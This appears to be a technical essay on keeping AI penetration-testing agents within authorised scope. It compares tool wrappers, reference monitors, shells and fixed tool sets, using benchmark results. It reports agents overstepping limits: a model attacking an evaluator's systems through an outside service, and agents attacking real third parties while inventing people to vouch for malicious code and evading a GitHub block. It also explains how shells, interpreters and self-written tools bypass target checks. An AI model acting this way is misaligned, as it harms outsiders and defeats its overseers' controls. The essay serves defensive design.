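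A wrapper can replace free-form commands with a menu of entries such as "show the operating system version" or "list the members of the administrators group". The agent picks an entry, and the wrapper supplies the exact command. Someone has to read each entry and decide what it could contact, which is tedious for twenty entries but can't be done for arbitrary text. The menu also makes the administrator's account easier to control, because the wrapper can hold the password and use it only on the hosts the client agreed to. A login that works on 192.0.2.17 often works on many other machines.

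For anything outside the menu, the remaining protection has to be on the client's network, between the remote machine and whatever it might reach.

### Restrictions already in the tools

Several testing suites have built-in target checks because human testers also choose wrong targets. These checks are useful beneath a wrapper, but their default settings suit a careful person better than an agent.

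Metasploit Pro, the commercial edition, lets the tester give each project a network range. According to Rapid7's *Creating and Managing Projects*, the range only sets the default targets unless the tester also ticks "Restrict to network range", which stops Metasploit Pro from running any task against an address outside the range. Rapid7's *Pro API Methods Reference* shows that software can set the same restriction when it creates a project, so a harness could switch it on every time. An old copy of the underlying check, on the code-quality service Code Climate, approves every target if the restriction is off or the range is empty. Current versions may differ, but the empty-range case is worth testing. With the old code, a harness that failed to load the scope file and sent an empty range would disable the protection even with the restriction switched on.

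Burp Suite, a widely used set of tools for testing websites, can enforce scope on the requests themselves. PortSwigger's *Scope settings* describes an option to drop every out-of-scope request, even one the browser explicitly makes. For traffic that goes through Burp, this deals with the web scanner's problem of pages that load material from elsewhere. The rules can be simple prefixes or, as in PortSwigger's *Scope*, combinations of protocol, host or address range, port and path. A blank host, port or path matches any value, so an unfinished rule can be wider than its author meant. The rules also ignore the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, which often identifies the record a request will change.

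ZAP has four modes. ZAP's *Modes* recommends Protected mode, which allows the user to take potentially dangerous actions only on addresses in scope. Standard mode restricts nothing. The scope starts out empty, according to ZAP's *Scope*, so Protected mode blocks these actions everywhere until an address is added. However, a tester writing in Secure Ideas' *Twelve Days of ZAPmas* found that ZAP started in Standard mode. Software can also change the mode through ZAP's programming interface, and the change persists between sessions. An agent with full access to that interface could therefore turn off its own restriction, perhaps only to get a failed scan to work. The wrapper should set the mode before each run and prevent the agent from changing it.

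Newer tools for automated testing have the check built in. pentest-ai loads a scope file at startup and refuses the agent's tool calls to out-of-scope hosts. A scope guard also covers its tool for raw web requests. pentest-ai can also load tools from other MCP servers, and a server that runs its own scanner may never pass the target through pentest-ai's check. An operator should therefore try an out-of-scope call through one of those tools before relying on the guard.

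RedGNAT's *Safe-harbor design*, from a small open-source project, gives every attack technique a scope object that is fixed for the whole run and that no technique can widen. This meets the premise that the agent can't change D. However, each technique calls the check itself, so the protection depends on every contributor remembering to include that call. Noumi and colleagues put the check in the path that all calls share, so a new tool gets it automatically.

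### Lists of permitted programs

Some testing agents restrict which programs the model can run and treat that as scope control. One is protoPen, which operates radio and network testing equipment. Its shell tool runs only the 31 programs listed in protoPen's *Security Model*, including Nmap, web scanners, password guessers and two general download tools. A second list blocks 23 commands, such as those for deleting files, shutting down the machine and changing its firewall.

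These lists are a sensible protection for the tester's own machine, but they don't limit whom the agent attacks. A scan of 192.0.2.10 and a scan of the payroll database both start Nmap, which is on the list. If P is the set of permitted programs, the lists test whether τ ∈ P, whereas the scope rule depends on whether u ∈ D. A fixed tool set already restricts which programs the agent can run, because the agent can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer, but the targets still need to be checked.

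protoPen's other layers don't close the gap. Each action has a risk level, and a mode chosen for the engagement sets the highest level allowed, which limits the kind of action but not its target. There is even a check called scope validation, but it scores from 0 to 100 how relevant a request is to security work, and rejects those below 40. A request to scan a stranger's server for weaknesses would presumably score very well. protoPen presents the whole model as ensuring that the agent can't exceed the authorised scope, by accident or on purpose, yet none of the layers it documents compares an address with a list of authorised ones.

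A buyer can check this by asking the vendor to run a permitted tool against a forbidden test machine and show the refusal.

### Four calls in the example engagement

Suppose the harness offers the agent three wrapped tools: a port scan, a short list of exploits, and a menu of commands for machines the client has supplied a login for. The agent makes these calls on the second day of the test.

| Call | Arguments | Verdict |
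|---|---|---|
| 1. Port scan | targets 192.0.2.0/24; ports 22 and 443 | Refuse: the range contains 192.0.2.40 |
| 2. Port scan | targets 192.0.2.16/28; ports 22 and 443 | Run: all 16 addresses are in scope |
| 3. Exploit | target 192.0.2.17; exploit E-12; an extra setting with the value 203.0.113.9 | Refuse: the extra setting is a second address |
| 4. List a folder | host 192.0.2.17; login test-1; folder P:\reports | Run: the host is in scope and the login is valid there |

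The log has a line for each request, each verdict and each result:

```
13 Oct 10:02:11  1  request  port_scan 192.0.2.0/24 ports 22,443
13 Oct 10:02:11  1  refused  out of scope: contains 192.0.2.40
13 Oct 10:02:30  2  request  port_scan 192.0.2.16/28 ports 22,443
13 Oct 10:02:30  2  allowed  16 addresses, rule EXAMPLE-01
13 Oct 10:03:12  2  result   42 s, digest 7c1e
13 Oct 10:20:45  3  request  exploit E-12 192.0.2.17 extra 203.0.113.9
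13 Oct 10:20:45  3  refused  second address: 203.0.113.9
13 Oct 10:31:08  4  request  list_folder 192.0.2.17 test-1 P:\reports
13 Oct 10:31:08  4  allowed  192.0.2.17, rule EXAMPLE-01
13 Oct 10:31:10  4  result   2 s, digest a90b
```

The agent recovers from the first refusal by asking for a smaller range. In the third call, it tried to set the return connection's address, perhaps copying a value from an exploit's public description. It can repeat the call without that setting, and the wrapper will supply the tester's address.

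The fourth call is the only violation, though it looks the most harmless. On 192.0.2.17, drive P is a shared folder on the payroll server, so listing it made an authorised machine connect to 192.0.2.40. The log doesn't show this connection because the wrapper recorded the only address it had. A stricter menu entry that accepted only folders on the machine's own disk would have blocked the request, but whoever wrote it would have had to think of shared drives beforehand.

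## Why a shell puts actions beyond the wrapper

The wrappers in the example engagement check every call that reaches them, but the claim of zero violations holds only if every action goes through them. An agent that also has a general shell can act without going through them. The US Air Force faced nearly the same problem around 1970, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write and run their own programs on it. No system on the market could guarantee that such a program would read only what its author had clearance for. In the agent's case, the client's hosts and other people's hosts take the place of the secret files.

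### What a reference monitor requires

A panel of experts studied the question for the Air Force. Its report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), introduced the reference monitor, the small trusted component whose logic Noumi and colleagues borrow for their wrapper. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, gives its three requirements and what goes wrong without each:

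- It is always invoked, which means that every access passes through it. Otherwise a program can go around it and break the policy. Security engineers call this complete mediation.
- It is tamper-proof. Otherwise an attacker can alter it so that it skips its checks.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A flawed monitor doesn't enforce the policy, and nobody can rule out flaws in a program too large to examine.

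These requirements apply to any policy, whether it is a list of permitted hosts or a set of clearances. They are still current. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires the same three properties in almost the same words. However, none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that entry, so an organisation can follow NIST's baseline for high-risk systems without having a reference monitor.

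With a fixed tool set, a wrapper can meet all three requirements. The harness offers no route to the network except the wrapped tools, the agent can't write to the wrapper's files, and the code that compares an address with the scope is short. Adding a shell creates another route:

```
model > harness > wrapper > scanner     > operating system > network
model > harness > shell   > any program > operating system > network
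```

On an ordinary Linux or Windows machine, a program requests network connections from the operating system. The operating system usually grants them, whichever user account started the program, and has no copy of the client's authorisation. This process doesn't involve the wrapper, so the wrapper is no longer always invoked, even though its code is unchanged and it still handles every request it receives correctly.

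The shell can also weaken the other two properties. If it runs under the same user account as the wrapper, the agent can edit the wrapper, its log and the scope file. Running the wrapper under a separate account prevents this, but the agent can still choose not to use the wrapper.

The wrapper also loses its small size, though this is less obvious. A team might try to restore complete mediation by sending every shell command through the wrapper first. The wrapper would then have the same trouble with every program on the machine that it had with Nmap's options. Code that handles all of those programs is neither small nor easy to verify.

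According to Irvine, the designer of a secure system decides which resources programs may use directly and which they may use only through an intermediary, and puts the checks in the intermediary. A team that wraps Nmap and then adds a shell has put an intermediary in front of Nmap, but the resource that needed one was the network.

### Why the text of a program doesn't give its target

The wrapper could read a command or script before it runs and look for addresses in it. This sometimes works, because a script that connects to one fixed address usually contains that address.

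Suppose, though, that the agent finds a configuration file on 192.0.2.17 and writes a short program to read the file and test whether the backup server it names is reachable. The server's address is in the file, not in the program, and the server belongs to the client's hosting firm, which never agreed to the test. Another program might fetch a page from app.example.com and follow the links on it. The addresses in those links aren't on the agent's machine until the page arrives.

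The set of hosts that a program contacts is T(p, x, r), where p is the program's text, x is the data it reads from its own machine, and r is whatever other machines send back while it runs. A check before the run can use p, and may be able to use x if someone knows in advance which files the program will open, but it can't use r because those responses don't exist yet.

Even with complete knowledge of the inputs, no method can determine for every program whether it will leave scope. Suppose we add a line that connects to the payroll database to the end of any program q that makes no connections itself. The combined program leaves scope if and only if q finishes. A checker that was always right about such programs could be used to determine whether q finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

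A safe checker is still possible despite this result, because it can refuse any program it can't prove harmless. It would allow a script that sorts a file or connects to one fixed host inside the scope. It would refuse the program that reads the configuration file, the one that follows links, and nearly any other program whose next target depends on what the last one returned. Much of what penetration testers write works this way, so the team would have little reason to offer a shell with this restriction.

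The difficulty disappears when the program runs, because to request a connection it must give the operating system a specific numeric address, however its text was written. A check at that point could compare the address with the scope, but a wrapper around Nmap does not intercept the program's connection requests.

### Programs already on the machine

A machine set up for penetration testing has many programs that can open a network connection. Browsers, file-transfer tools and remote-login clients exist for that purpose. Others do it as a secondary function, such as an editor that can open remote files or a document converter that loads the pictures on a web page. Security staff use the term *living-off-the-land binary* for a legitimate program, already on a system, that can also serve an attacker's purpose. The term comes from the study of intruders who prefer software that administrators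 use every day, but an agent may pick such a program simply because it is the handiest.

The wrapper needs the destination of each connection to check it against the scope. When the shell starts a program directly, the wrapper receives nothing. If the team routes shell commands through the wrapper, it receives only the text of each command.

The usual response is to forbid a list of commands and to lengthen the list after an incident. Such a list has the same weakness as protoPen's lists, because it names programs rather than targets. Banning every program that can reach a network would make the list effective, but most of these programs have proper uses in the test, so the ban would also remove most of what the team wanted from a shell. The list also goes out of date, as updates bring new features and an agent with permission to install software adds programs that nobody reviewed.

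A list of permitted commands is stricter because it blocks anything unfamiliar, but it still has to include the commands the work requires. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports what the company's AI Red Team found in six months of assessing agents. Many of those agents did software development, so their lists had to allow running a project's tests and installing packages. Both commands execute code that the list's author has never seen. When an attacker can influence that code, the team considers permission to run these commands equivalent to permission to run anything.

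NVIDIA is concerned with outsiders who manipulate an agent, and most of the agents it encountered were chat assistants, not penetration testers. Its finding also applies to penetration-testing agents because it concerns what the permitted commands do. A package installer runs the code in a package whether an attacker, the agent or someone else wrote it.

### Interpreters

An *interpreter* is a program, such as Python, that runs code supplied to it as text. The operating system starts Python whether a script counts the lines in a log or tries a password on every machine in a network, so both scripts look like the same program from outside.

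To check the script's targets, the wrapper would need to see the connections the script makes as it runs. At best it receives the script's text, which may not contain the target, for the reasons above. Searching the text for suspicious words works no better than searching for addresses, because the same functions connect to 192.0.2.40 and to 192.0.2.10. Scripts also often call those functions through a library, so the function names appear in another file.

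Adding Python to the forbidden list is hard because many security tools are Python programs, and researchers often publish a demonstration of a newly found flaw as a script, which the tester adapts to the client's system. A ban on Python also wouldn't cover other interpreters, including the shell itself, the ones browsers use for web pages, and the scripting systems in Nmap and Metasploit. A list that covered all of them would ban most of the tools in the test.

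Some teams have a second language model read each command or script before it runs. This is more flexible than a list, since a model can recognise a port scan in code it has never seen before. But NVIDIA says that such reviewers, like lists, give only limited defence. A reviewer tends to approve development commands because they are ordinary, and NVIDIA's team could often persuade models to accept a harmful request by presenting it as debugging. A penetration test makes the reviewer's job harder because nearly everything the agent does looks like an attack. The reviewer has to judge whose machine the agent is attacking, and it can do that only if the command or script shows the target.

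### Tools the agent writes

Coding is one of language models' strongest skills, so an agent that lacks a tool can often write one. A short program that tries to connect to each port of a machine in turn is a port scanner, even if the agent doesn't call it one. An agent might write one simply because the wrapped scanner is slow or returns its results in an awkward format.

The wrapper can check a program that the agent writes during an engagement only if the program is registered with the wrapper and every call to it goes through the wrapper. Neither happens by default. The harness's list of tools was complete when the engagement began, and nothing adds the new program to it. A list of forbidden commands can't help, because its author could not have included a program that didn't exist yet.

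A list of permitted commands blocks any command that isn't on it. But if the list includes an interpreter, a compiler or a test runner, an agent can run an unlisted tool as input to that program. Removing the shell doesn't always solve the problem. NVIDIA found that tools for reading and writing files can be enough to run code. Some files, such as start-up scripts and settings files, contain instructions that another program later carries out, so an agent that can write to them can get code run without issuing a command. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system block writes outside a workspace from which nothing can execute. Anyone with a fixed tool set should check whether any of its tools can write to such files, since one that saves notes or reports looks like the least dangerous.

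The new tool may not even run on the agent's machine. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In a case like this, even a perfect record of every program on the agent's machine would show only text going to a website, because the connections to the target start on the outside service's computers.

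### Where command lists help

The ever-longer list has a precedent in the history of the reference monitor. Irvine recounts how specialist teams broke into computer systems and told the manufacturers what they had found. The manufacturers repaired those flaws, usually introducing new ones, and the teams broke in again. Anderson also concluded that a team's failure to break in doesn't show that a system is secure, because the team may have missed something. Similarly, an operator who tries fifty commands and sees them all refused still doesn't know whether the command list would stop others.

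Lists of permitted commands still protect the tester's own machine, and a short list leaves less for a person to review. NVIDIA advises teams not to offer a command line if they can avoid it. Otherwise, it recommends a strict list of permitted commands in an isolated environment that blocks outgoing connections by default. On systems that properly enforced such a network rule, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The list reduces clutter and accidents, but the network rule is the main limit on where the agent can connect.

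### Wrappers still stop mistakes

Wrappers are still useful when an agent has a shell. An agent on a penetration test mostly makes slips and is not trying to escape its wrappers. Most of these slips happen with the tools it uses most, which will often be the wrapped ones because they are easier to call correctly. A wrapper that catches the wrong digit in 192.0.2.40 protects the payroll database even if the agent also has a shell.

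Anderson described the computers of 1972 in similar terms. Their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental, so the controls were "there to contain accidents or errors". The panel thought this hopelessly inadequate for the Air Force, which had to plan for a hostile user who could write programs. An agent falls somewhere between an accident-prone user and a hostile one. It usually isn't trying to do harm, but it can program as well as the hostile user could, and an out-of-scope action may serve its goal.

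Suppose that over many tests an agent makes 40 attempts to act outside the scope. The wrappers stop the 30 that use wrapped tools, but the ten that go through the shell proceed. If all the attempts are equally serious, the wrappers have prevented three quarters of the harm. An operator who removed them because they can't guarantee anything would have 40 violations instead of ten.

That calculation assumes that the agent accepts each refusal. If it instead retries a fraction r of the refused actions through the shell, 10 + 30r actions proceed.

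| | Accepts every refusal (r = 0) | Retries 12 of the 30 (r = 0.4) | Retries all 30 (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the wrappers' log | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Out-of-scope actions that proceed | 10 | 22 | 40 |
| Out-of-scope actions prevented | 30 | 18 | 0 |

The wrappers' log is identical in all three columns. It shows 30 refusals and no out-of-scope call that ran, which looks like a perfect record. It doesn't include the ten attempts through the shell, so an operator who relies on the log can't calculate the share in the example.

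The size of r probably depends on why the agent made the attempt. An agent that mistyped an address has no use for the wrong host, so it corrects the address. An agent that found a password that might work on a backup server still has a reason to reach that server after the refusal. The middle column shows the result if 18 of the 30 refusals were slips, all of which the agent dropped, and 12 were leads of this kind, all of which it pursued. In that case, the wrappers would have stopped the 18 accidental attempts but only delayed the other 12.

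Nobody seems to have measured r for penetration-testing agents, but there is reason to expect it isn't zero. In Caldwell and colleagues' helpdesk task, during a run without a scope restriction, the agent turned to the internal function after the permitted route had failed twice. AISI found that every model it examined in its own cyber evaluations sometimes attempted out-of-scope or forbidden actions. The models often used several methods across an evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single run. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that produced them can miss cases. The counts don't show what an agent does immediately after a wrapper refuses it.

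The agent's instructions and the wording of the refusal may also matter. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* reports that free use of a shell or code makes offensive action more likely, and lists obstacles such as an "access denied" message among the possible cues. It also warns about motivational instructions, such as telling an agent to analyse an error and find a way to proceed. These findings suggest an innocent way for r to rise. If the wrapper returns a bare error, the agent could assume the scanner is broken and, following its instructions to work around broken things, run the same scan from the shell.

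A refusal should therefore state that the target is out of scope and that the agent should report it and move on. This is easy to add, but the agent may ignore the instruction. The operator can also compare the wrappers' log with an independent record of network traffic. If the log shows a refusal for 192.0.2.40 at 10:02 and the traffic record shows a connection to that address at 10:05, the agent reached it another way.

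### The UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026

*Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes a serious incident during AISI's own test of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, 19 in total by AISI's count.

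| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, each agent worked in a Kali Linux virtual machine, where it could run commands, write code and use penetration-testing tools without human approval. AISI had also given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Their connections to the outside were ones that AISI had allowed.

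Pignati (2026) explains in *Not an Isolated Case*, an article for a company that sells agent security, that AISI did not provide a fixed set of tools because the choice of tools might have revealed the intended solution and the test might have understated the models' abilities. He also notes that an agent could have solved both ranges without the open internet. Willison (2026) wrote on his weblog that the lack of any network restriction was the most surprising part of the affair.

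In the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours, the agent searched the web for terms connected with the fictional network and found a real open-source project that happened to match. By Gooding's account, it wrongly concluded that software inside the range would download the project's next release. It then tried to get malicious code into the project and invented several people to vouch for the code, but a maintainer rejected it. The agent was mistaken about its target, but its attempt to reach it was deliberate and very persistent. Pignati relates that when GitHub, which hosts the project, blocked the agent's first attempt to open an account, the agent connected by another route and created several. This is the kind of behaviour that would push r up, although here a website had refused the agent, not a wrapper.

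The 19 actions in 122 runs are not evidence for or against wrappers. AISI describes no target-checking wrappers in the set-up and had no comparison group that used them, so nobody can say how many of the 19 actions wrappers would have stopped. The actions are also not independent events, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. With so few affected runs, the rate in another setting could be very different.

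The runs also don't measure how well agents keep to a stated scope, because AISI had not told the agents which uses of the internet it forbade or that they must not deceive people. In some runs the instructions mistakenly implied that no permitted solution existed, and Gooding reports that this error affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI doesn't think the error fully explains this behavior, because some agents with correct instructions did the same. Still, a client's test would normally have a written scope, and the filters might be on.

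The kinds of actions the agents took are more informative about wrappers than their frequency. In the episodes that AISI describes most fully, the agents opened accounts, proposed changes to software, posted messages and sent files to strangers. These are all ordinary uses of the web. Even a faultless target check around the scanner, the exploit framework and the remote-execution tool would have missed them, because none of them would have passed through it.

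People stopped the worst of the activity when a maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July, after three days of activity, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI now plans to add monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and to give its cyber ranges the fine-grained network controls that all its other evaluations already had. These controls apply to a connection whether it comes from a scanner, a browser or a program the agent has just written.

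## What a fixed tool set costs in capability

The wrappers' guarantee depends on every action passing through a target check. An operator can restore that condition by leaving out the shell, but the agent can then do only what somebody has built a tool for. The evidence on how this affects capability is mixed. One developer's agent failed a web challenge with ten purpose-built tools and solved it in ten turns with only a shell. In a larger experiment, a model that chose among five high-level tasks succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best agent with a shell succeeded in 3. These results can both be right because the effect depends on what the tools contain, how long the task is and how well the model writes commands.

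### What the agent can no longer do

The most obvious limit of a fixed tool set is that the agent can't take a step that no tool covers. Suppose the port scan in the example engagement finds a service on 192.0.2.31, a stock-control program that the client's own staff wrote fifteen years ago. Nmap reports an open port but can't identify the software. None of the exploits on the wrapper's short list apply, because nobody outside the company has seen the program. The agent can report the service but can't test it, although old in-house software is a likely place for a serious flaw.

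An agent with an interpreter could write a small client for an unfamiliar service, work out the message format from the replies, and then check how the service handles unexpected input. Without an interpreter, the agent can't do this or adapt the scripts that researchers publish for new flaws. A team can add such a script to a fixed tool set, but someone has to vet and wrap it first, and the test may be over by then.

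A shell also lets the agent combine many operations in one command. Suppose the client has supplied two test accounts on app.example.com, and the agent wants to know whether one account can open any of the other's 300 invoices. With a shell, it can write a loop that logs in, keeps the session cookie (the token a site uses to recognise a logged-in visitor), requests all 300 pages and prints only the ones that opened. With a tool that sends one web request per call, it needs 300 calls, three times the ScopeBench limit for a whole task, and the model has to read every response. The tool could accept a list of pages, but only if its builder had anticipated this case.

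pwnkit's *Shell-First Rationale*, a documentation page for an AI security tool, describes a test in which chaining seems to have decided the outcome. The developers had built ten tools with typed arguments, such as one for submitting a form. They tried the agent on a challenge from a public set by XBOW, in which it had to log in, keep the cookie, explore the pages behind the login, gain access it shouldn't have and extract a hidden string.

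| Tools offered | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten structured tools | More than 20, over several attempts | Failed |
| Shell only | 10 | Solved at the first attempt |
| Both | 15 to 25 | Solved some of the time |

The developers' explanation is that models saw a huge number of ordinary command-line programs in training, but have to learn a new tool from its description. Choosing among ten tools also takes effort. A single shell command could handle the login, cookie, redirects and response, which took four calls with the structured tools.

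This is a single challenge, and the result may reflect those ten tools more than structured tools in general. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of other systems on what appears to be the same challenge, and an agent with 30 tools solved it. But that agent could also run Python, which gave it another way to chain steps. The third row of the table is relevant to teams that wrap their main tools and then add a shell. On this challenge, offering both was less reliable than offering the shell alone, and it would also have lost the wrappers' guarantee.

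### The labour of building tools

Each wrapped tool needs defined fields, a target check, code that turns the output into something the model can use, and tests. Someone also has to revisit the wrapper when the underlying program changes. If a team spends two days wrapping each of 40 tools, then half a day per tool every quarter on upkeep, that comes to 80 working days at the start and another 80 every year. A shell needs almost none of this work, because the agent reads the program's help text and adapts.

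The labour does add some capability. Deng and colleagues reviewed records of 200 failed runs and attributed 26% of the failures to a missing tool or incorrect syntax. A fixed tool set makes missing tools more common and incorrect syntax rarer, so it could increase or reduce these failures overall. When Deng and colleagues gave one older system the missing documentation and usage instructions, its completion rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

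Specialised systems can also do worse on other kinds of targets. Cochise, a system in the same comparison, came with techniques for attacking Windows networks. With the model GPT-4o, it was the only one of five systems to compromise any machine on a practice Windows network. On 13 general practice machines, it broke into four, while the two best systems broke into six each. A tool set built for one kind of client can likewise fit the next client badly.

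### The tools that agents use

Peng and colleagues surveyed published testing agents and sorted their tools into three groups. *General tools* run Python or shell commands. *Security tools* do a particular job, such as scanning a network or guessing passwords. *Specialised tools*, such as Metasploit or a web browser, keep a session open while the agent reacts to the output. Most of the systems can run Python, so few have a strictly fixed tool set.

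Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source systems on 22 of XBOW's web challenges, twice each, using the same DeepSeek model. They gave two points for each success on an easy challenge, three for a medium one and five for a hard one, for a maximum of 130. For comparison, they also gave two commercial coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, a Kali Linux terminal and a short prompt. These scored 72 and 69, more than most of the specialised systems, but the best of those scored 88.

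Tinyctfer, a testing system built on Claude Code, made the model verify flaws through a dedicated Python tool and scored lower than plain Claude Code. One possible reason, based on the logs, is that the agent missed details in a site's replies. In one challenge, plain Claude Code sent a request from the terminal and saw the reply, which named the character the site had refused. Tinyctfer had to write a script for the same request and recorded only that the attempt was blocked, so it lacked the clue it needed for its next attempt.

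A wrapper can lose information in the same way if it reduces a reply to "failed". But returning everything can crash the session, as happened in another challenge when the output of one tool call was longer than the model's entire context. A wrapper could return the reply up to a length limit and let the agent ask for more.

In successful runs, the agents mostly used the simplest tools, which sent web requests, ran Python or ran shell commands. When the best-scoring system, CTFSOLVER, ran with Claude Opus 4.6, 59% of its calls on solved challenges were web requests and 12% ran Python. A wrapper can check a web request about as easily as a scan, since the address has its own field, but it can't do that for a Python script. A fixed tool set could therefore still allow most of this agent's calls, but the share of challenges the agent could still solve might be much lower, because it would fail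 a challenge if even one of fifty calls had to be a script.

More tools don't automatically help. Peng and colleagues ran one system, CyberStrikeAI, with 30 tools and again with 115.

| | 30 tools | 115 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 28 | 32 |
| Medium challenges | 27 | 21 |
| Hard challenges | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 58 |

The three-point difference is smaller than the reward for solving one hard challenge, so it could easily be chance. The agent solved one medium challenge with 30 tools, but with 115 it failed without ever calling the tool made for that kind of flaw.

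The smaller set held up partly because the agent wrote substitutes for the tools it lacked. Python's share of its calls rose from 11% on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones, though the substitutes weren't enough on hard challenges. If every action had to pass a target check, the agent would have no unrestricted Python tool, so it would probably lose more capability than this comparison suggests.

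Good tools can also reduce the need for custom code. In XBow-Comp, which is built on Kimi CLI, GPT-5.2 made 32% of its calls to Python and scored 55. In CTFSOLVER, which has more tools for particular web-testing jobs, it made 3% of its calls to Python and scored 74. The two systems differ in other ways, and GPT-5.2 tended to stop early in XBow-Comp, so the tools don't account for the whole difference in score.

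### Where a restricted interface helps

The best evidence for restricting the model comes from attacks that pass through several machines. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines each for *Incalmo*. The goal was to copy out important data in ten of the networks and to gain full control of key machines in the other 30. An agent had five attempts at each network, of up to 75 minutes each. It succeeded on a network if it reached at least one goal in at least one attempt.

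The agent with a shell used a prompt that the team had written with an expert from a leading model developer. It was the best of several existing systems on the first ten networks. In the team's own system, Incalmo, the model instead chose among five tasks:

- scan a network
- search a machine for useful information
- move to another machine
- gain higher privileges
- copy data out

Programs with no language model carried out each task. To move to another machine, for example, a program looked up which known flaws might give access to it, found a matching exploit in a library and ran it. Other programs kept a database of what the agent had discovered, worked out possible attack routes, and maintained connections to the machines it had taken over.

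With Claude Sonnet 4 in both systems, Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks and the shell agent in 3. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks, and the shell agent did so in none. But Incalmo reached every goal in only nine networks. It missed goals in the others, sometimes because the model stopped after reaching the first one. The shell agent reached at most 24% of the goals in any network.

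Singer and colleagues read the logs to see how the shell agent failed. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to any attack that could work. It also got between 6% and 41% of the relevant tasks wrong, for instance by making an error in a complicated exploit it wrote from scratch. When it did take over a machine, it often controlled it by repeating the exploit, which became more fragile with each machine added to the chain. The record of past output also grew, and in one run of 108 commands, a single command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths.

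In ablations that removed one part of Incalmo at a time, the fixed list of tools did not help by itself, so the results do not show that a fixed list beats a shell.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full Incalmo, with ten different models | 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| 19 low-level tasks instead of the five high-level ones | 0 of 10 networks with any of the ten models |
| Model has no access to the database of discoveries or the route finder | 1 to 5 fewer networks than full Incalmo |
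| A language model (Claude Sonnet 3.5) carries out all five tasks | 0 of 3 networks |
| Shell agent with Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison | 2 of 10 networks |

The version with 19 low-level tasks, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw, is the closest to what a team gets by wrapping its existing tools one at a time. It did worse than the shell, even though the model could still consult the database and the route finder. The full version benefited from the expertise built into the programs behind its five tasks. They picked the exploit, set up a dependable connection and kept track of the results, so the model had fewer chances to make mistakes. In the last ablation, each language model had at most ten interactions per task, which may have limited its performance. When a language model took over only the movement between machines, the system still succeeded in all three networks.

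The experiment also provides little evidence about missing tools, because all the networks contained known kinds of vulnerability and the same team built both the networks and the library of attacks. None of the networks had defenders or an equivalent of the in-house program on 192.0.2.31. Incalmo failed on three networks, all of which needed a second scan from inside the network. It had a tool for that scan, but the model did not take into account that a scan from a different starting point can show different machines.

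Incalmo's tool set is not entirely fixed either, because the model requests tasks by writing short Python functions that can also use Python's standard library. One function can loop over every network and scan each in turn, which restores some of the chaining lost with separate tools. But the standard library can also open network connections, so an operator who copied the design to keep the model within scope would have to run these functions somewhere they have no direct network access.

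### A comparison from network management

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment that varied the interface more directly. Agents had to reconfigure a simulated network that already carried other customers' traffic, a task that involved no attack. The experiment changed only how the agents could act, and kept the model, instructions and step limit the same.

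In the main test, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's network of 25, move two others and remove one. It failed in all six runs with a raw shell and succeeded in all six with a typed request that described the whole service. If the two interfaces were equally good, the chance that six differing pairs would all favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. The shell agent typically set up about 85% of the connections before it reached the 40-step limit. It used about 375,000 tokens per run, while the typed request took 3 steps and 42,000 tokens. Because the limit stopped the shell agent early, its figures don't measure how many steps or tokens it would have needed to finish.

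As in Incalmo, the successful interface contained much of the solution, because engineers had already written the code that applies a change across several devices, checks it and undoes it if something fails. Bracciale and colleagues say that this moves the engineering out of each run and into the shared layer. Their results can't separate the effect of typed fields from that of this code.

They also tried a milder restriction, a command line that accepts only configuration commands and lets the agent restore an earlier state. On the simpler job of connecting a new customer, the agent succeeded in 7 of 20 runs with this interface and 4 of 20 with the raw shell. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the restriction lowered the agent's success rate.

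The researchers expect the shell to do better when a task, such as fine-tuning network routes, needs a setting that the typed request has no field for, but they haven't tested this yet. Penetration testing probably has more such tasks than network management does, because a tester looks for behaviour that nobody planned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a well-built tool can beat a shell on a job its builders foresaw, but weak evidence about how the two compare over a whole penetration test.

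### A ten-step test in numbers

A simple model shows how missing tools and faulty commands trade off. Suppose a test has n steps and fails if any step fails. With a fixed tool set, let c be the chance that some tool covers a given step, and r the chance that a covered step works. With a shell that can attempt anything, let s be the chance that a step works. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability (cr)^n with the fixed set and s^n with the shell.

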